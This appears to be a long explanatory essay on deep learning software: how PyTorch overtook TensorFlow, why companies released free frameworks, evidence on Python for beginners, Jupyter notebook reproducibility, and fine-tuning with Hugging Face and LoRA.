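TensorFlow's designers chose graphs because software that has the whole graph before it starts can rearrange the work, divide it among many machines, or run it on a phone that has no Python. PyTorch gave up much of this in favour of eager execution, which runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it. Printing `h` then shows numbers, and a line such as `if loss > 1:` works as it does in any other Python program. That line fails in a TensorFlow 1 graph because `loss` has no value yet, so the programmer has to use a special operation, `tf.cond`, instead.

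Beginners felt the difference most. For *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (2022), Langenkamp and Yue interviewed 23 people who worked with machine learning. According to a summary of the study by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, several moved to PyTorch because they found TensorFlow's graphs counter-intuitive and hard to learn. Eager execution also helped experienced researchers. One example in the summary is the Tree-LSTM, a network for language whose connections follow the grammar of each sentence, so that almost every sentence needs a different graph. TensorFlow 1 had operations for loops and branches, so Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell exaggerate when they call such designs "previously unimaginable" with graphs, but those operations were much more awkward than Python's own.

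TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, made eager execution the default and Keras the main way to define a network. Programmers could still run code as a graph for speed. PyTorch, which already used eager execution, later added graph compilation with torch.compile, and the two frameworks now feel similar.

### How PyTorch overtook TensorFlow

TensorFlow had the early lead. *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* (El aoun, Tidjon and colleagues, 2022) examined popular Python projects on GitHub and found that TensorFlow was the most common framework but was losing ground to PyTorch from 2019. The share of these projects using deep learning libraries rose from 2% in 2015 to 80% in 2019. Every project in the sample used such a library at some point, so the rise shows when these projects adopted one, not how common deep learning was in Python programming generally.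 About 46% of the projects used at least two libraries, so a gain for one framework was not always a loss for another.

Researchers shifted heavily to PyTorch. In June 2022, it accounted for 62% of the implementations on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their public code, compared with 7% for TensorFlow and 1% for JAX. PyTorch's share later reached almost 70%, according to *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025). *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) uses data from the same website to report that PyTorch was used in about 80% of the 2023 papers that named a framework at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The data series ended when Meta shut the site down in July 2025 (Codesota, *Trending papers, with their scores*).

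Outside research, the gap between TensorFlow and PyTorch is smaller and the figures are less reliable. A 2023 Stack Overflow survey of programmers, also quoted in the *Comparative Survey*, had TensorFlow slightly ahead. On Kaggle, where people compete to build the best model for a shared dataset, PyTorch has been overtaking TensorFlow since late 2023, though TensorFlow still leads in the total for all years (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). There are also brand votes, which measure reputation, and a framework's reputation can last after its use declines. In IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), TensorFlow beat PyTorch by about six points in the vote for market leader, while PyTorch won the vote for innovation leader by 45.0% to 29.8%.

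For 2026, the decisions of the software's maintainers are better evidence than any of these shares. In Google's *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, TensorFlow's developers recommend Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new work in generative AI. For TensorFlow, they promise critical bug fixes and new versions that keep up with changes in other software. Hugging Face is dropping TensorFlow and Flax, a library for JAX, from its Transformers library, which many people use to load language models (InfoQ, December 2025). Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* names PyTorch as the sole framework underneath. PyTorch reached version 2.15 after three releases in one quarter, and its contributors closed more than 3,000 reported issues in one month, according to Simpson's *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (2026).

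Keras no longer depends on TensorFlow. Version 3 runs on TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch, and since its release the project has published its news separately from TensorFlow's (TensorFlow, 2025). JAX remains smaller but has a strong position on Google's chips. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought its 1% share in 2022 understated its growth, because Google's DeepMind had publicly adopted it. Hugging Face is still working with JAX developers to keep its models compatible.

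Ease of use probably started the move to PyTorch. The interviewees gave it as their reason, and Google made TensorFlow 2's interface more like PyTorch's. But ease of use doesn't fully explain the move, because PyTorch still led by 62% to 7% almost three years after TensorFlow 2 was released. By then a newcomer's colleagues were using PyTorch, and the code worth copying was written in it. Speed may also have contributed. The *Comparative Survey* cites a 2022 study in which training took about 25% less time in PyTorch.

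### What users of the free tools reported

Langenkamp and Yue also asked what happens when most builders use the same free software. All 23 interviewees used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, whereas at least five frameworks had large followings in 2016. This quick standardisation let people carry skills and code from one job or project to the next. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell therefore see frameworks as a possible means of governing AI.

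Interviewees could also try out ideas faster. PyTorch Lightning, an add-on, saved hours of debugging by summarising a network's weights. The tools also had communities where users answered questions, wrote tutorials and reported faults. Some users became major contributors and then got jobs at the company behind the framework.

To show how much this support matters, the researchers compared PyTorch with FastDownward, the most popular free tool for automated planning, a branch of AI in which software searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. To install FastDownward, they had to download a compressed archive and configure it by hand. When they searched the web for help with problems, they usually found no answer and had to turn to the project's own forum, whereas a PyTorch user could typically solve a problem with one search. They attribute the difference to PyTorch's team of full-time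 engineers, and argue that it draws researchers into deep learning for reasons unrelated to its scientific merit. Jobs also draw people to the field. In 2022, the website Indeed listed more than 15,000 positions mentioning deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and 8 for automated planning.

The comparison could mean that good tools helped deep learning spread, or equally that deep learning's success led to better tools. Companies paid engineers to polish PyTorch because deep learning was already producing results, and thousands of users will leave more answers online than a few hundred. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell concede that the two effects are hard to separate. The interviews are also limited as evidence about the skill barrier, because everyone interviewed had already learned a framework. They don't show how many people tried and gave up, or how many would have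 managed with worse tools.

### Why Google and Meta released their frameworks

Keras began as one engineer's project, with the stated aim of democratizing AI. Keras' *On the importance of democratizing Artificial Intelligence* describes the intended user as "anyone with an idea and with some basic computer science literacy". It gives the example of George Hotz, who started on a car autopilot by connecting a Keras network to a dashboard camera. People at the large companies spoke in similar terms. Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, said that Facebook's research laboratory sponsored PyTorch because the lab's only aim was "to solve AI".

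Companies also had business reasons to give frameworks away. A company that does so can hire people who already know its framework, and can judge candidates by the code they have contributed. Outsiders find faults and add features. When more people train networks, demand for computing rises, which helped Google more than Facebook because Google sold cloud services and Facebook had no comparable business in 2016. Free software can also give its owner influence over what becomes standard, such as which chips a framework supports. Yue and Nagle note that Meta's leaders have named control of the technology's future as a reason for the original investment.

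In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) analysed every change to PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers up to September 2022, and interviewed ten contributors who worked for other companies. They found that outside help was limited. Meta's employees made 84% of the commits (saved sets of changes) to PyTorch, Google's made 85% of those to TensorFlow, and Hugging Face's made 91% of those to Transformers.

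Meta pays for some of the outside work on PyTorch by hiring a consultancy called Quansight. In Yue and Nagle's figures for 2020 to 2023, Quansight made about a quarter of the commits from the 24 outside companies with the most contributors. Volunteers and others without a company affiliation contributed more by finding problems than by fixing them. Over PyTorch's history, they reported 32% of the issues and wrote 11% of the commits.

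The interviews give the clearest evidence that companies were motivated by selling computing. One engineer's employer had the "very first goal" of making PyTorch run well on its own graphics cards. Chip makers met privately with PyTorch's maintainers every two weeks to discuss unannounced products, and outsiders found it hard to work on the parts of the code these meetings covered. Google had to cooperate with makers of rival chips because TensorFlow would have lost users to PyTorch if it had run badly on NVIDIA's cards.

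An owner's influence over the standard depended on how it behaved. Interviewees described Meta's maintainers as open to discussion and Google's as working from a plan that outsiders never saw. One said that he would not have guessed that PyTorch came from Facebook, "whereas with Google it's kind of obvious". Only ten of the 350 people invited by email agreed to be interviewed, and none of them worked for Google, Meta or Hugging Face, so these are outsiders' impressions. They are consistent with the shares, though, since researchers left TensorFlow, which Google controlled more tightly than Meta did PyTorch.

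### PyTorch's move to a foundation

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after shared software. The licence stayed the same, so anyone could use the code as before, but other companies now had a say in PyTorch's future. NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Meta on the governing board at the start, and IBM, Intel, Hugging Face and others followed.

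Yue and Nagle used the move to test whether Meta's control had kept other companies away. They followed 4,138 contributors month by month from April 2020 to September 2023. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed up, while Meta's fell sharply after a brief rise, so the project as a whole gained only a little. All of the outside increase came from chip makers. Cloud providers and companies that build applications contributed at the same rate as before.

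Their explanation is that chip makers had the most to lose. An application uses only PyTorch's commands, which Meta was unlikely to change much. A chip maker has to write code that connects its hardware to PyTorch's internals, and Meta could have dropped support for that hardware after the work was done. The investment became safer once Meta could no longer make that decision alone.

The timing leaves room for doubt, because ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement and the boom that followed gave chip makers another strong reason to support PyTorch. The result held when Yue and Nagle compared the changes with those among contributors to TensorFlow, which stayed with Google. But the boom favoured PyTorch over TensorFlow, so this comparison does not fully rule out the boom as an explanation. Nagle's laboratory also receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no part in the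 analysis. The foundation did not end Meta's control of daily work. As late as July 2024, only Meta's employees could give final approval to code changes.

### Who gains from free tools

Critics argue that giving frameworks away strengthens the companies that own computing power. A free framework removes much of the skill barrier, but users still have to pay to train their models. As more people learn to build large models, the market for chips and cloud services grows, and companies that sell these sit on the PyTorch Foundation's board. Nebius, an AI cloud company, joined the foundation as a Platinum member in October 2026, and PyTorch (2026) called the foundation "vendor-neutral" when announcing this. Volunteers also improve the frameworks without pay, and Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research in which volunteers worried about providing free labour for a dominant company.

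A company that hosts an open-source project can also change its licence. Without consulting contributors, Hugging Face replaced the open licence of text-generation-inference, its software for running language models, with a restrictive one. One interviewee worked for a start-up that stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects as a result.

Defenders of company-backed software can cite the same incident. An open licence lets anyone copy the existing code and keep developing it, as a handful of companies did. Many useful networks, like the digit classifier, also need only a laptop. A framework that runs on several makers' chips should weaken whichever company dominates the chip market, because customers can switch without rewriting their programs.

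Google is now trying to make that switch easy. In October 2026 it released TorchTPU, a joint project with Meta that runs PyTorch directly on Google's TPU chips. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), Google's earlier attempt, from 2020, did not support eager execution and required changes throughout a program. With TorchTPU, a user replaces `.to("cuda")` with `.to("tpu")`, although a model designed for graphics cards may need further changes to reach full speed. The developers checked it on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. That is a big advance on Mince's tests, in which 44% of PyTorch functions failed at least partly, though popular models are an easier test. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold on AI* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the release as an attack on NVIDIA's position. Google has also begun selling TPUs to outside customers,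 and some run in Meta's data centres, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

The critics are right about who profits, since even the challenge to NVIDIA comes from another very large company. The right to copy PyTorch is also less useful than it sounds, because a copy would start without the employees who have written most of the code. But owning a framework has given its owner less power than the critics suggest. Google created TensorFlow, made most of the commits to it and controlled its plans, yet researchers still switched to other frameworks. Google now adapts its chips to PyTorch, which began at a competitor.

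## Whether Python is easier to learn, and why deep learning settled on it

TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use Python as their main language, although Python is slow at arithmetic. People usually explain its success by saying that beginners find it easier than languages such as Java and C++, and that scientists had already written many of the Python libraries that deep learning needed. Education researchers have tested the claim about beginners several times, with conflicting results. The evidence about libraries comes mainly from the history of the tools.

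### Experiments with beginners

Python needs less text than many languages to do the same thing. This program prints the numbers from 0 to 9:

```
for i in range(10):
    print(i)
```

In Java, the traditional way to write it is:

```
public class Count {
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
            System.out.println(i);
        }
    }
}
```

Stefik and Siebert (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, tested whether such differences matter to people who have never programmed. They randomly assigned 72 students to six languages, about 12 to each. They had created one of the languages, Randomo, as a placebo by replacing another language's keywords with random characters, so that "if" became a colon. The students received sample programs but no teaching. They had six minutes for each of six small tasks and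 did the last three without the samples.

On average, students got 53% of a program right in Python, 43% in Perl, 40% in Java and 34% in Randomo. Python's lead over Randomo was statistically significant, but the leads of Perl and Java were not. With 12 students per language, the 13-point gap between Python and Java could be due to chance (p = 0.141), so the experiment did not establish that Python is easier than Java. Even in Python, only one of the 12 students correctly wrote the double equals sign that tests whether two values are equal.

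In an experiment at the University of Campinas in Brazil, three lecturers taught the same introductory course in C in one semester and in Python in another, to 391 students in total. The failure rate was 16.9% in Python and 23.1% in C, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the dropout rate did not differ. The difference was clearer on the final exam, where the Python students scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on average, which would put a typical Python student ahead of about 65% of the C students. The Python students also completed more of the assignments. Since the two versions ran in different semesters, the groups may have differed in other ways.

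In *Teaching Introductory Programming*, Koulouri, Lauria and Macredie followed more than 750 students over four years at Brunel University in London, changing one thing about the course each year. They counted the loops, conditions and bugs in the students' programs, and found students learned programming concepts more easily in Python than in Java. Teaching problem-solving before programming also improved results significantly.

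*A Data-Driven Approach to Compare the Syntactic Difficulty of Programming Languages* (Lokkila, Christopoulos and Laakso, 2023) is the largest comparison of Python with Java by number of programs. It covers 219,454 submissions from 715 students in four Finnish courses. About 59% of the Java submissions failed to run properly, compared with 51–52% of the Python ones. But the exercises differed between the courses, and nobody checked how much programming the students already knew.

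In their counts, errors also appeared at different times. In Java, 54% of submissions failed while the program was being translated and checked, before it started, and 4% failed while running. In Python, 24% failed before starting and 27% while running. Python doesn't check most of a line's meaning until it reaches that line, so a misspelt name in the line that saves a trained network may cause an error only after hours of training.

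### Studies that found no advantage

zyBooks, a publisher of online textbooks, sells similar introductory books for Python, C++ and Java, with many nearly identical exercises. Its software records every attempt, and Alzahrani, Vahid and colleagues (2018), in *Python Versus C++*, used these records to compare 1,927 students at 20 universities on 11 short exercises. They counted a student as struggling if the exercise took more than 15 minutes, or if it took more than five minutes and more than three attempts and both figures were over twice those of the fastest fifth of the class. By this measure, 26% of the Python students struggled, compared with 13% of the C++ students.

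The gap remained when the researchers looked only at courses with no computing prerequisite. They then read some of the submissions and found that few students in either language had trouble with syntax. The usual problem was working out what a loop should do. They suggested that C++ might train students to think more precisely, but called this conjecture.

A larger study did not find that Python was harder. Gordon, Lysecky and Vahid (2022), in *Programming learners struggle as much in Python as in C++ or Java*, compared 6,804 students in 56 courses on nine longer exercises. The three languages did not differ significantly in median time, number of runs or share of students who struggled. One common mistake shows why the language made little difference. To find the largest of three numbers, many students checked whether a was greater than both b and c, then whether b was greater than both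 a and c, and otherwise chose c. If the numbers are 9, 9 and 2, this method wrongly gives 2 in any language.

Pass rates also changed little when the University of Helsinki moved its open online course from Java to Python. They rose from 31.6% to 33.2% in the version with weekly deadlines and from 9.7% to 11.4% in the version without them, according to Kaila, Luukkainen and colleagues (2023) in *On Changing the Curriculum Programming Language from Java to Python (Discussion Paper)*. The course material had changed too, so these small gains may not be due to Python. Ten of 16 instructors thought students had found Java harder, and the other six had no opinion.

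### How large the advantage is

The studies conflict partly because they measured different stages of learning. Stefik and Siebert's students had two hours and no teacher, so they had to guess what the symbols meant. The zyBooks students had read several chapters by the time they reached most of the exercises, and probably no longer had to guess. Their textbook also avoided some of the most confusing parts of C++. The Campinas students learned C, in which beginners have to deal with memory addresses much sooner than in Java or Python.

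The zyBooks software also removed one of Python's practical advantages. Students in all three languages typed into a browser window and pressed "Run", without having to install anything or translate a program before starting it. Only Stefik and Siebert assigned individual students to languages at random. In the zyBooks studies, less prepared students may have been more likely to take Python courses, which could hide an advantage of Python or even make it look harder.

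Python probably gives beginners a modest advantage over C, perhaps a few tenths of a standard deviation on an exam. The advantage over Java or C++ may disappear once students have a good textbook and a browser tool. Any such advantage is small compared with the months of work a network took in 2010, and it matters less now that AI systems often write the script. It also doesn't explain why deep learning chose Python over other easy languages. In Stefik and Siebert's experiment, students did slightly better in Ruby than in Python, at 56%, yet no major framework used Ruby as its main language.

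### How slow Python runs fast code

Python had a mature collection of scientific libraries, most of them built on NumPy, while Ruby largely lacked such a collection. Each number in an ordinary Python list is a separate object labeled with its type. To multiply two lists number by number, Python has to look up the types and find the right operation for every pair. A NumPy array stores plain numbers of one type in a single block of memory, along with a short description of how to read them.

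The 60,000 MNIST images, stored as 32-bit numbers, fill a block of 188 million bytes. The description gives the type and the shape (60,000 by 784). It also gives the distance from one pixel to the next, which is 4 bytes, and to the same pixel in the next image, which is 3,136 bytes. The NumPy digit classifier used `.T` to swap the rows and columns of an array. NumPy does this by swapping the two sizes and the two distances in the description, without moving any data.

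The classifier's first matrix multiplication, `images @ W1`, processes 64 images at a time and involves about five million individual multiplications. Python handles the line once, passing the addresses and descriptions of the two arrays to a compiled routine that does all the arithmetic and returns a new array. The routine usually comes from an implementation of BLAS, a standard set of operations on vectors and matrices. As Raschka and colleagues explain, processor makers such as Intel supply their own fast versions. When a faster version comes out, libraries built on NumPy speed up too, without users having to change their programs.

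Frameworks connect Python to their C++ code in much the same way. Li, Rajbahadur and Bezemer (2024), in *Studying the Impact of TensorFlow and PyTorch Bindings*, describe tools that generate the connecting code. Calling C++ from Python works well when each line of Python starts a large calculation. A program that loops over the pixels one by one in Python loses nearly all the benefit, so the builder still has to learn to write calculations on whole arrays.

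NumPy's array became the common format because it let one library use another's results directly. A biologist could load microscope images with one library, filter them with a second, plot them with a third and give the same array to a framework. New libraries had good reason to accept NumPy arrays because their likely users already stored data that way. The first version of NumPy, then called Numeric, dates from the mid-1990s, long before the frameworks. By 2019, almost half of the machine learning projects on GitHub used SciPy, a library of scientific routines for NumPy arrays, according to Raschka and colleagues.

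NumPy cannot compute gradients automatically or use a graphics card, so the frameworks have their own arrays, called tensors. But they kept many of NumPy's conventions. PyTorch can use a NumPy array's memory without copying it, and JAX provides its own versions of most NumPy functions under the same names. Someone who had analysed data in Python therefore already knew part of how to use these frameworks.

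### From Lua to Python

Torch is a useful test of whether these libraries mattered. Torch7 used Lua, a small language with few rules that game developers often use for scripts. One version of Lua runs loops much faster than standard Python, and Torch also had good graphics-card code. But Torch users had far fewer libraries for loading data, statistics and plotting than Python users did, and newcomers had to learn a language that few scientists knew.

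PyTorch's developers kept much of Torch's compiled C and CUDA code and built a Python framework around it. Users moved to the new framework, and work on the Lua version soon stopped. This suggests that researchers cared more about Python and its libraries than about Lua's simplicity or speed. But PyTorch also added automatic differentiation of ordinary code, whereas Torch7 users had mostly built networks from ready-made blocks, and TensorFlow had already brought many people to Python. It is therefore unclear from this history how many users would have moved for the language alone.

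Deep learning did not settle on Python for its speed. Li and colleagues compared Python, C#, Rust and JavaScript while keeping the compiled code the same. They trained and ran several networks using versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch made for each language. In PyTorch, Python was the slowest language for training, and C# was more than twice as fast on LeNet-5, a digit reader with 61,706 parameters. The gap is probably smaller for large networks, where the graphics card spends longer on each operation.

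The other languages offered less. PyTorch's JavaScript version could run trained networks but not train them, and only the Python versions of the two frameworks had ready-made parts for BERT, a language model. These gaps give newcomers a good reason to choose Python. More than 56% of machine learning projects on GitHub already used it, according to a study that Li and colleagues cite. But they compared versions from 2021, when Python had long been dominant, so the gaps may be a result of Python's success as well as a cause.

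Python's libraries probably explain why it beat Lua and Ruby. MATLAB and R had large collections of libraries too, but Python's price and range help explain why it beat them. MATLAB cost money and R was mainly for statistics, whereas a developer could use Python for free to download images, train a network and run a website that used the result.

### Notebooks and free graphics cards

Many people first meet Python's scientific libraries in a Jupyter notebook, a document divided into cells of code and text. The reader runs one cell at a time and sees its numbers or pictures underneath. *Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Research in Jupyter Notebooks* (2018) explains that a notebook combines code, results and explanation in a form that is easy to share. A beginner can open a tutorial on the digit classifier, change the hidden layer from 100 units to 200, and see how this affects the score.

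Mathematica, a commercial program for mathematics, already had notebooks in 1988. Jupyter made them free and brought them to Python. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, found 22,578 Python notebooks in repositories linked to biomedical papers. NumPy was the module these notebooks imported most often, ahead of pandas, a library for tables, and Matplotlib, which draws graphs.

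A notebook still needs a computer with the right software, and training larger networks requires a graphics card. Google's Colab, which opened to the public in 2017, runs notebooks on Google's machines and soon offered free use of a graphics card. Google installs the driver, the CUDA software and the main libraries, so the user only has to open a link, choose a graphics card from a menu and run the cells. At least for small projects, users no longer had to buy a card or set it up. Free sessions end after some hours, and Google doesn't guarantee that a card will be available.

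Colab gave Python another advantage by letting people run most shared deep learning tutorials in a browser. It can't be the reason the main frameworks use Python, because they already did when Colab arrived.

### Installation problems and broken notebooks

The compiled code that makes Python fast also makes it harder to install. A framework has to match the version of Python, the operating system, the graphics card's driver and often particular versions of CUDA and cuDNN. A library that needs NumPy 1 also can't share an installation with one that needs NumPy 2. Programmers usually keep a separate set of libraries for each project, which beginners have to learn to do. Teaching assistants in Helsinki told Kaila and colleagues that Java's system for managing libraries tended to cause fewer problems than Python's.

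Notebooks add a different problem, because users can run cells in any order and as often as they like. Suppose one cell contains:

```
images = images / 255
```

The first run changes the brightness range from 0–255 to 0–1. If the user accidentally runs the cell again, the range becomes 0–0.004, and the network may learn badly without any error message. The notebook shows the line only once, so somebody who later runs every cell from top to bottom will get different results. The effects of deleted code can also remain in memory. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) describes a notebook in which a function's old name remained and hid an error until the user reran the cell that defined it.

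The largest study of how often public notebooks still work, by Pimentel and colleagues, examined 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub repositories created between January 2013 and April 2018. Only 24.11% ran without an error and about 4% gave the same results, according to *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025). Running the cells in other orders later raised the share with the same results from 4.90% to 15.04%, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025).

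Samuel and Mietchen tried to rerun the notebooks linked to biomedical papers, using the original code:

| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
|---|---|
| Python notebooks found | 22,578 |
| Came with a list of required libraries | 15,817 |
| All listed libraries could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Only 5.6% of the notebooks the researchers tried to rerun gave the same results. The most common errors came from modules that Python could not find or import. These errors stopped 6,588 notebooks even though every listed library had been installed, probably because many of the lists were incomplete. The researchers ran everything automatically. A person with some experience could fix many of these errors in minutes, but a beginner often could not.

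*Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) separates such minor faults from serious ones. Of 42,546 popular notebooks, 34,659 did not run, but the study classed only 21.3% as "truly pathologically non-executable". Many of the rest had problems such as a missing data file or a wrong setting. Even so, repairs using a language model made only 5.4% of the broken notebooks run completely.

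Containers solve part of the problem by packaging a program with the libraries it needs. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues built containers automatically for 443 of the biomedical notebooks (*Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, 2026). This fixed 66.7% of the earlier failures caused by libraries, but 53.7% of the notebooks still reproduced few of their original results. Some newer notebook systems, such as Marimo, address the problem of cells run out of order by automatically rerunning every cell that depends on a changed one (*FlowBook*, 2026).

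Neither solution can supply data that the author never shared. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) tested 19 scientific notebooks by hand and fully reproduced the results of two, using the original code. Of the 15 that definitely failed, 11 lacked data files.

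## How shared code and trained models let people start from finished work

A repository, a public store of a project's files, can include the data files and lists of libraries that many of the broken notebooks lacked. Some repositories also include a network's trained weights, and people who download these can skip most of the training as well as most of the programming.

### What a repository adds to a paper

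GitHub is the best-known website for sharing code. It keeps every earlier version of a project, and anyone can copy a public project with one command, report a bug or suggest a fix. The repository for a deep learning paper usually contains the code that defines the network, and often the training code and a settings file.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) write in *Position* that page limits keep some details out of a paper, so those details appear only in the code. They add that the code sometimes differs from what the paper describes.

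It is easy to overlook how images must be prepared for a trained model. For ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs, each colour value must be scaled to a number from 0 to 1, then have an average subtracted and be divided by a typical spread. For red, the average is 0.485 and the spread is 0.229, so the brightest red, 255 in an ordinary image file, becomes (1 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 2.25. A builder who feeds in 255 instead gets bad answers and no error message. The model's repository on Hugging Face has a small file with these numbers, which Hugging Face's software can read to prepare the images.

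Some authors publish everything needed to train the network again. Others publish only the weights and the code to run them, so developers can use the model without seeing how it was made. Hicsonmez and his co-authors write that companies often choose the second option as a compromise between secrecy and openness.

A method with usable code should spread further, but this is hard to prove. At five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025, papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. Large research groups have more time to tidy their code and also have more readers, and authors have more reason to publish their code when their paper is already attracting attention. People can also cite a paper without running its code.

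The same study measures reuse more directly by counting how often one repository acknowledges code from another. The most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. Many of the top repositories belong to large models with public weights.

### From a downloaded model to a new one

Weights are often too large for GitHub, which blocks files larger than 100 MB. Caffe's users got round this with a list called the Model Zoo, in which each entry gave a network's design and settings and linked to a weights file stored elsewhere. Hugging Face put the designs, settings and weights together in one collection, the Hub. The Hub began in 2019 as a way to distribute PyTorch versions of two language models, BERT and GPT-2, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

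Suppose a botanist has 1,000 labelled photographs of five kinds of orchid and wants a program that tells them apart. ResNet-50 has already learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.28 million pictures from ImageNet. With Hugging Face's Transformers library, the botanist can write:

```
model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "microsoft/resnet-50", num_labels=5, ignore_mismatched_sizes=True)

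for p in model.resnet.parameters():
    p.requires_grad = False

# the usual PyTorch training loop goes here

model.push_to_hub("orchids")
```

The first command downloads the network. Its last layer has 1,000 outputs and the botanist asked for five, so the library replaces that layer with a new one that has random weights. The next two lines freeze the other layers so that training will not change them. The botanist then trains the new layer on the orchids, and the last line publishes the result for others to download in the same way.

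This is a simple form of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. It works because the frozen layers turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers that represent its edges, textures and shapes. Numbers that help distinguish 1,000 kinds of object are likely to help classify orchids too, and the new layer only has to learn how much weight to give each number.

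We can roughly estimate how much this saves by assuming a graphics card that trains ResNet-50 on 400 images a second, a plausible speed for a good card of the late 2010s.

| | Training ResNet-50 from the start | Training a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,280,000 | 1,000 |
| Passes through the images | 90 | 10 |
| Images processed in total | 115.2 million | 10,000 |
| Parameters to learn | 25.6 million | 10,245 |
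| Time on the card | 80 hours | 25 seconds |

The 10,245 parameters are 2,048 weights for each of the five orchids plus five biases. A laptop that processed ten images a second would finish in about 17 minutes, and the real time would be shorter because frozen layers need no backward pass. The botanist therefore doesn't need a graphics card.

The botanist needs less data because the network no longer has to learn from orchids what an edge or a petal-like shape is. If the botanist trained all 25.6 million parameters from random values on 1,000 pictures, the network could memorise them and fail on new ones. The new layer has about ten parameters for every picture, so memorising is still possible, and the botanist has to keep some photographs aside for testing.

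A person who downloads a finished network also benefits from its makers' experience, because they have already chosen its design, its starting values and how its learning rate falls over 90 passes through the training data. That kind of work took Krizhevsky about a year. The botanist still has to label the photographs correctly, divide them into training and test sets and pick a few settings.

Fine-tuning saves less work when the new task is unlike the old one. Features learned from holiday photographs and pictures of dogs are likely to help less with ultrasound scans. A builder with enough data can also unfreeze the other layers and train them in small steps, which often improves the result but takes more computing.

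### Low-rank adaptation

Large language models are harder to fine-tune because they need so much memory. In a common setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes during training: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for values the optimiser stores. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 112 GB, more than a single graphics card usually has. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this memory use.

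The weights of one layer form a matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is a small number that the builder chooses:

output = Wx + BAx

For a tiny layer with m = 2, n = 3 and r = 1, B could be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 0, −1). The correction BA then has the rows (3, 0, −1) and (6, 0, −2), so five learned numbers produce six corrections. In general, LoRA trains r(m + n) parameters instead of mn. The reduction is trivial in this example, but for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16,777,216, which is 256 times fewer.

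If every layer had that shape, the 7-billion-parameter model would have about 27 million parameters to train. The frozen weights would take 14 GB, and the trained parameters, with the data needed to update them, would take less than half a gigabyte. Both methods also need memory for results from the forward pass, but the LoRA version can fit on a good gaming card. The builder can also publish the correction alone, a file of about 55 MB, for people who already have the original model.

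In the small example, the second row is twice the first, because with r = 1 one row is always a multiple of the other. LoRA therefore relies on the new task needing only a fairly simple change to the model, which is more likely for a new style or format than for a large body of new knowledge. LoRA also saves much less time than memory, because each example still passes forwards and backwards through the frozen layers. It avoids calculating gradients for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic.

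Longpre and colleagues partly credit LoRA for a large change in who publishes models. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people made small additions to it, many for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to over 50%. But a popular free image generator and a way to adapt it with little computing power arrived at nearly the same time, so the figures don't show how much of the change LoRA caused by itself.

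### Three million models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. By late October 2026, the counter on the site's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960.

Many of these models descend from others. People who upload a model can name the one they started from, and Laufer and colleagues used these records to draw family trees. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 147 members in five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants. Five are fine-tuned models, and 13 are quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller machine. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

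Other families are far larger. In a report from the summer of 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 based on Google's models. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

Such totals exaggerate how many people are building something new. Someone can make a quantised copy with a standard tool and hardly any knowledge of training, and in the Granite family those copies outnumber fine-tuned models among the direct descendants. Most uploads also have few users. In the first seven months of 2026, 85.6% of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*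 (2026). A model with few downloads can still be useful, since one like the orchid classifier may only ever need one user.

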